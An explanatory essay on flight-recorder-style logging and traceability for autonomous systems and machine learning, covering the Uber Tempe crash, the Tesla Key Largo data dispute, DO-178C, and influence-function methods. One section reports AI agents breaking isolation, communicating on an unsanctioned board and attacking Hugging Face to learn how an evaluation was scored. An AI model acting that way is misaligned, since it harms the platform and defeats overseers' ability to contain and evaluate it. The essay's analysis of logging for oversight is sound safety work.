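In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously record what the machine sensed, what it did and relevant parts of its internal state. Without one, they argue, investigators could not discover why a robot caused an accident, and there would be no firm basis for holding anyone responsible. They also point to aviation, where public trust depends partly on open and thorough accident investigations; a recorder is therefore of little use without an independent body to analyse its data.

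The proposal goes further than the rules for vehicle recorders because it includes the machine's internal state. That state is easy to record for a robot that follows written rules, because the recorder can store which rule applied. For a neural network, the internal state is a list of activations that nobody can read directly, and it can be larger than the input image. It is usually better to record the input and keep the model, because engineers can recalculate every activation later.

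Winfield and Jirotka's two aims can also conflict. EASA discusses accident records only in the context of official safety investigations, whereas an ethical black box would also help to establish responsibility. A company or pilot who expects a recording to appear in court has a reason to want it short and vague. But victims also need evidence, so it would be wrong to reserve the recordings for safety investigators. A reasonable compromise is to record everything needed for either purpose and set different rules for who may see it.

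### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructed what the system had done:

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
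|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected an object, which the system classified as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar (a laser scanner) detected it, and the system changed the class to "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The class switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified the object as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It changed the class back to "other" and planned to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | It classified the object as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second delay before taking action |
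| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down |

Every time the system reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and lost track of where the object was heading. It also had no provision for pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crossing. Uber had added the delay to prevent needless emergency braking.

This explanation came from detections, classes, predicted paths and the planner's decisions, together with Uber's account of how the software worked. A record about the size of the 86 MB log could have held most of this information. The standard crash data would have been almost useless. A five-second recording would have begun after the radar first detected Herzberg, and it would have shown that the car kept going without showing that the software repeatedly changed its classification of her.

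No one could tell from the log why the system classified the object as a vehicle one moment and as something else the next. Finding out would have required replaying the original model with edited inputs. Uber did run a later version of its software on data from the crash. That version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than four seconds left. This is useful evidence about the repair, but it is a single case, and the engineers already knew what the software should do.

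The investigators had a detailed record of the machine's errors, but they also needed a record of the person in the driver's seat to understand why she did not correct them. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for much of the trip and looking up about a second before impact. The Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

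Newer driving systems may be harder to investigate from logs. Uber's software passed a list of labelled objects from one part to the next, which made the list easy to save. A network that goes directly from camera images to a planned path may have no such list. The model that Priyadershi and colleagues tested generates written explanations, but these sometimes stayed the same when its path changed by many metres. For systems like these, the recorded input and an exact copy of the model matter more than any log of what the model reported.

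### A crash record that Tesla said it did not have

In April 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. When the case went to trial in 2025, the crash data were part of the dispute.

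The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a package of data, including video, to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and had then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the package. A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla then found that the package had been on its servers. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. The jury found the company 33% responsible for the crash.

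The missing package was important because the other evidence was incomplete. Tesla argued that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. An ordinary event data recorder can show that, but not what Autopilot had detected ahead or whether it could have warned the driver.

In this dispute, the car did record the data, but one party to the case controlled the only intact copy and nobody else could tell whether it existed. A rule that specified only what to record would therefore not have prevented the dispute. The AI Act has a similar weakness. Under Article 21, authorities can request logs from a provider "to the extent such logs are under their control", so they depend on the provider to know which logs it has.

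### Agent logs after the Hugging Face break-in

Recording is a different problem for AI agents, which act through text and computer commands. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR was able to establish the scale of the incident from their logs. In its August 2026 report, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

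The numbers are much more certain than the motive, because investigators can see directly from a log of messages and commands who took part. A finding about motive relies on what the agents wrote, and written reasoning does not always reflect the actual reasons for an action. The case also shows why investigators need to connect logs from different agents. If each agent had had a separate log, with no shared clock or identifiers, investigators could have studied one agent in detail and missed the other 699.

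### Cost, privacy and control

Much of the cost of a vehicle recorder comes from saving the data to permanent memory during a crash. If a car records ten values of four bytes each, 20 seconds of data at ten samples a second takes only 8 kB. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety and a group from the engineering body IEEE therefore told NHTSA that the new rule requires little extra memory and no major redesign. Suppliers replied that a recorder may need larger capacitors, which supply power while it saves the data after the battery fails. Larger capacitors can require changes to the circuit board and its housing, and might even require new crash tests. NHTSA accepted enough of this argument to grant the delay, which it estimates will save the industry $36 million to $90 million in total. That is a modest saving for an entire industry, and the delay means that recorders will capture only five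 seconds of data in crashes for several more years.

Privacy is a stronger reason to limit what a car or cockpit records. Road video captures passers-by who never agreed to it, and a crew camera films people at work for hours to explain an event that may never happen. A log of detections is much less intrusive because it contains no faces, although times and places can still identify a driver. But the most intrusive records, such as the video of Uber's driver, are often the most informative. The best compromise is usually to record in a short loop, which the recorder overwrites unless an event that needs explaining triggers it to save the data.

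The EU protects drivers by making crash data anonymous. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the recorder may not store the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number or anything else that identifies the car or its owner. National authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis. This prevents routine surveillance but makes it harder to match a crash record with the video and software version that a manufacturer holds for the same car.

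In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and anyone else needs consent or a legal exception to access it. The IEEE group warned NHTSA that outsiders could copy or delete a record through the diagnostic port after a crash. It proposed encrypted keys that would lock the record to everyone except the owner and others with a legal right to it. The keys would not protect a copy on a manufacturer's server.

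Regulators could deal with the server copy by requiring a receipt. When a system saves or uploads data after an incident, it would calculate a short digital fingerprint of the file and send it to the owner and an independent body, with the time and a list of the file's contents. This would have little effect on privacy, because the fingerprint would reveal nothing about the people in the recording. The receipt would show that the file exists, and any later change to the file would produce a different fingerprint. The manufacturer could read the data to fix faults but could not delete the data until the investigators released it. In the Florida case, the plaintiffs would have known within minutes of the crash that there was a recording and which company had it.

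## Can behaviour be traced to requirements, data and training?

A flight recording can show that the aircraft detector scored a glider too low for it to be displayed, but not how the detector came to behave that way. To find that out, investigators need records of how the developers built the detector. In conventional software, they could follow documented links from a wrong output to a line of code, and from there to the requirement behind it. A neural network has no such line of code, so developers have to link other records.

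### The links that DO-178C requires

DO-178C requires engineers to link their documents in both directions. For the most critical software, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* lists four levels: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. Engineers must be able to trace every system requirement down to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back up to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against the developer even if it works correctly. NASA explains that the links can help engineers find design elements that nobody has coded, and code that matches no design element.

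*DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to changes in the standard, describes three more links for testing:

- from requirements to test cases, to check that the tests cover every requirement
- from test cases to test procedures, to check that the procedures carry out every case
- from test procedures to results, to check that somebody has run them all

The required depth of assurance depends on how critical the software is. According to *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), software at design assurance level D may need assurance only for its high-level requirements, while from level C upwards the objectives cover requirements at every level. This helps explain why a network at level D, such as the cruise-level adviser, is easier to approve.

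### Why the link to learned behaviour is statistical

A reviewer can read the line of code that compares an aircraft's distance with one nautical mile and see that it matches the requirement. No single weight in a network corresponds to a requirement in this way. Luettig and colleagues give the example of requiring a model to recognise an object with 98% probability. Developers can show that the model achieves this on a sample of test images, which links the requirement to the average behaviour of the whole network.

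A model can meet a requirement for average performance while failing on every input of a rare type. For example, if gliders make up 1% of the aircraft in the test images, a detector could miss all of them and still meet a requirement to detect 98% of aircraft. In conventional software, a wrong output usually means that the code or a requirement is wrong, but a missed glider may be one of the errors that the requirement allows.

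*Runway Sign Classifier* treated the data sets as high-level requirements and the trained networks as low-level requirements at level C, but could not trace the networks back to the data. It also could not identify derived requirements, which for a network would include any behaviour it had learned that nobody asked for. It justified both objectives by using two different networks and a monitor that blocks the output when the networks disagree. This limits the harm that untraceable behaviour can do but does not make the behaviour traceable.

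### A chain of records

Regulators still want as much traceability as developers can provide. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects developers to document the whole process from raw data to deployed model, so that engineers and auditors can find the root causes of anomalies. The table shows what this documentation could contain for the detector.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the pilot of any aircraft within two kilometres |
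| Data requirement | Include every type of aircraft in every kind of weather |
| Dataset version and labels | Version 7, with the source of each image, the labelling instructions and the labeller |
| Training code and settings | Versions of the code and its libraries, the hardware, the number of passes through the data |
| Random seed | The number that determines the starting weights and the order of the images |
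| Trained weights | A digital fingerprint of the file |
| Converted model | The conversion tool, its settings and a fingerprint of the result |
| Deployed version | Which aircraft carry the model, and since when |
| Test results | The score for each test image, with the versions of the model and test set |
| Field reports | The time, place and recorded image of each known error |

Each record has to identify the exact versions of the records it depends on. Otherwise, a team could look for a fault in version 7 of the data when the model was trained on version 6.

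*Runway Sign Classifier* shows how a team can build the early part of this chain. Its data requirements specify three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges of distance, height and sideways offset. The developers tagged each image with the requirements it meets, and a program called DataTrace used the tags to link images and requirements in both directions and to chart how well the images covered each requirement. Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, handles large image collections poorly, so the team added DVC, which stores the images on a server and gives Git a small text file that refers to them.

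These images came from flight simulators, so the weather and distance were presumably known exactly. With real photographs, someone would have to measure or estimate the weather and distance, and each tag could be wrong.

### Following a missed glider back through the chain

Suppose a pilot reports a glider 800 metres ahead that the detector never displayed, and the recorder kept the image. The investigators work backwards:

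1. **Deployed version.** The model's fingerprint matches the approved release, so nobody installed the wrong file.
2. **Surrounding software.** In the system that Cima and colleagues describe, conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels for the network. A tracker then passes on an object only after confirming it. Either step could lose a glider. Here, the glider is well inside one tile and the network scored it at 30%, below the threshold of 50%, so the fault is in the network.
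3. **Converted model.** The original trained weights give the same tile a score of 31%, so the conversion did not cause the miss.
4. **Test results.** The detector found 98.5% of all aircraft but only nine of 40 gliders. The test report had no separate figure for gliders.
5. **Dataset and labels.** The training set has 2,000 images of gliders, and in 1,500 of them the glider has no box around it. Training therefore taught the network to treat most gliders as background.
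6. **Data requirement.** The labelling instructions said to mark "powered aircraft", which came from the data requirement. The system requirement says "any aircraft".

The mistake was in the link between the system requirement and the data requirement. The investigators found it without an interpretability method, and they can fix it by correcting the requirement, adding the missing boxes and retraining. They could also use the same records to find other models trained on the faulty labels.

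But the records do not show how the labels affected the network's weights. They point to the missing boxes as the main suspected cause of this miss, but they do not prove it or show why the network found nine gliders and missed 31. To test whether the missing boxes were the cause, the team has to retrain the network with corrected labels and try the image again.

If the labels had been correct and gliders had been common in the data, the investigators could have checked all ten records and found nothing wrong. The chain also covers only what somebody chose to record. If nobody had tagged vapour trails, a search of the records could not show that most of the training aircraft had them.

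### Knowing which data went in

A developer who keeps such records can claim to know which data went into a model, to be able to rebuild it, and to know which training examples caused a particular output. Each claim is harder to support than the one before it.

Version control and fingerprints are mostly enough to support a claim about which data the team used. However, a dataset version shows only what the team gave the training program, which may have skipped damaged files or stopped before it reached some images. The tools that keep the records can also make mistakes. Luettig and colleagues point out that aviation's criteria for which tools need qualification do not fit a data management tool, because it may neither produce nor check software. Engineers could check the tool's output instead, but with thousands of data sets that is impractical without a qualified program to do it.

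### Building the same model again

Retraining a model from its records is a much better check on them. If the new model's weights have the same fingerprint as the original's, the records contain everything that determined the result.

An exact match is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. Adding another 1 still changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of units and may combine their results in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow over millions of training steps because each step starts from the weights that the last one produced.

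Developers can fix the random seed and choose settings that force a consistent order, though this usually slows training. Even then, a different processor or library version may give different weights. Cima and colleagues list further obstacles: manufacturers keep their drivers secret, rented cloud computers may not run exactly what the developer expects, and the training framework TensorFlow had more than 12,000 source files in 2021. A team that may need to rebuild a model ten years later would have to preserve the hardware as well as the code.

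A looser standard is to train a model that performs equally well. This is probably enough to show that the training process is reliable, but not to investigate a single error, because two networks with the same average score can miss different gliders.

Inexact copies of the detector can still help an investigation. The team could train ten detectors that differ only in their random seeds and test each one on the recording of the glider. If nine miss it, the cause is probably in the data or settings. If only the original misses it, the error may depend on chance in that training run, and searching for a faulty label could waste time.

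### Which examples caused the miss?

Investigators could use influence functions, as the ventilator team did, to estimate which training images did most to lower the glider's score. The true answer comes from retraining without each image, which is far too expensive for a large data set. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for just 50 examples with a small language model, GPT-2. To average out chance, it used 50 random seeds and trained one full model and 50 reduced models for each:

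50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs

The averaging matters because one example usually has less effect than the choice of seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) removed single examples from a small data set about concrete. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation close to zero at first, and correlated strongly only after averaging over a very large number of seeds.

Researchers therefore often test influence estimates on groups of examples. They retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, record its output each time, and compare the ranking of these outputs with the ranking predicted from the estimates. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a score for this comparison, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

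The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the method. The standard formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens with neural networks. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) finds the formula comparatively inaccurate for models with many parameters. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence exactly, and its predictions of how outputs change with the training data are almost perfect on standard measures.

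*MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes MAGIC, which fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data so that the output depends only on the data. It then works backwards through the actual training run to calculate how a small change in the weight given to each training example would have affected the output. This suits an accident investigation, which concerns one particular model rather than the average of many possible ones. The best influence estimates therefore also require reproducible training, because the team must be able to replay the run. The training procedure must also be smooth enough for the calculation.

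Even an accurate estimate may not point to the examples an investigator expects. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three methods that need less computation on language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They chose a fact or a point of grammar, then trained one model with the sentences that contained it and one without. For cases that only the first model got right, they could then check whether the methods picked out those sentences. On average, the examples with high scores were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or grammar in question.

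Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, a simple keyword search found such documents better than an influence method did.

In the glider example, a list of influential images would therefore help investigators look for mistakes, but it would be weak evidence of a cause. The list might include the unlabelled gliders, or pictures of birds against a similar sky. Investigators would still have to correct or remove the suspect images and retrain the model to test whether they were the cause.

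### A record for every training example

In January 2026, Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, presented FG-Trac, a system that combines detailed records with influence estimates. It logs whether each example was for training, validation or testing, when the training program processed it, and which version of the model was involved. It also saves the model at several checkpoints, *c*, and estimates the influence of training example *j* on the output for example *i*:

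I(j → i) = Σ ∇L(θ_c, i) · ∇L(θ_c, j)

Here θ_c is the set of weights at a checkpoint, and each ∇L is the direction in which an example would change those weights. If two examples would change the weights in similar directions, the score is positive, because learning from one should reduce the error on the other.

FG-Trac protects the records by calculating a fingerprint for each log entry and combining the fingerprints in pairs until one is left. It stores that last fingerprint on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite unnoticed, so an auditor can detect a later change to any entry.

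Chen and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs, and on two sets of brain scans used to predict autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

| | CIFAR-10 | Autism scans | ADHD scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 60,000 | 871 | 582 |
| Accuracy without FG-Trac | 76.4% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy with FG-Trac | 76.2% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
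| Time for one pass through the data, without | 9.31 s | 0.53 s | 0.28 s |
| Time for one pass through the data, with | 9.47 s | 1.31 s | 0.83 s |
| Size of the records | 1.2 GB | 1.1 GB | 0.5 GB |

The system hardly changed accuracy and did not change prediction time. Training took less than 2% longer for the photographs but about 2.5 and 2.9 times as long for the scans. The team could retrieve the full history of every example, and all the fingerprints matched.

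Storage should not be an obstacle for the aircraft detector. The records grow in proportion to the number of examples and passes, so a million images would need about 20 GB for the same 100 passes. Computing the influence scores could be much more demanding, because each output under investigation requires a gradient for every training image at every checkpoint. With a million images and ten checkpoints, that is ten million gradients.

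The evidence for the influence scores is much weaker than that for the logs. Chen and colleagues checked one image of a deer, which had positive scores for other deer (8.85 to 12.14) and slightly negative ones for frogs, cats and horses (about −1.6). These scores are reasonable, but they do not show that removing the image from the training data would change any prediction. In the ADHD data, the system gave one participant a total influence of 7,486.968. An auditor could confirm that nobody had altered this number, but not that it was accurate, because the team did not retrain the model without that participant.

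Similarly, the fingerprints would preserve a wrong label as securely as a correct one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could bypass the logging before the fingerprint is stored. For a safety investigation, the most valuable part is probably the plain log of which examples the program used and when. It supports the claim about data, which ordinary version control leaves incomplete.

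### Does traceability make explanation unnecessary?

The glider case is a good argument that tracing a fault through records is sometimes enough. The investigators found the mistake, and the team could correct it and test the result without knowing how the network recognises gliders. Records also avoid the faithfulness problem that affects heat maps. Two investigators who check whether an image has a box around the glider should agree.

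One objection is that records show how developers made a model, but not what it learned. In the pneumonia case, a complete history of every patient's data would have shown no error. Researchers found the danger only because they could read the rule about asthma. Similarly, every image and label used to train the detector that relies on vapour trails could be accurate, because the fault would lie in a coincidence across thousands of them.

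The reply seems right for faults of this kind, but traceability is the better tool when somebody has made a mistake that a record can reveal, such as a wrong label, a missing requirement or a bad conversion. Nobody seems to have measured how many failures of learned systems are of each kind. If most come from mistakes that records can reveal, a developer with a limited budget should spend more on records than on interpretability methods.

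A blind trial could settle this for a given system. One team would train aircraft detectors with planted faults, some caused by mistakes in the records and others by coincidences in accurate data. Investigators would get the full chain of records for each detector and an example of an aircraft it missed. Half of them would also get interpretability methods. All the investigators would then name a cause and propose a repair.

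The organisers would test each diagnosis by training ten detectors with the proposed repair and ten without it, using the same ten random seeds for both groups. If the diagnosis is correct, the miss should disappear in most of the repaired detectors but not in those trained without the repair. The test images should include other aircraft affected by the same fault, so that a repair that fixes only one image does not count.

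If investigators find half of the causes from records alone, the trial needs about 55 faults per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% with interpretability methods. Showing that the methods add nothing would take more faults, because 55 per group leaves a margin of error of about 19 percentage points on the difference, and reducing that to ten would take about 190 per group. The organisers should report the two kinds of fault separately. If investigators with only the records did as well on coincidences as on mistakes, there would be a strong case for dropping the explanation requirement for that system. If they did well only on mistakes, developers would need both records and explanations.
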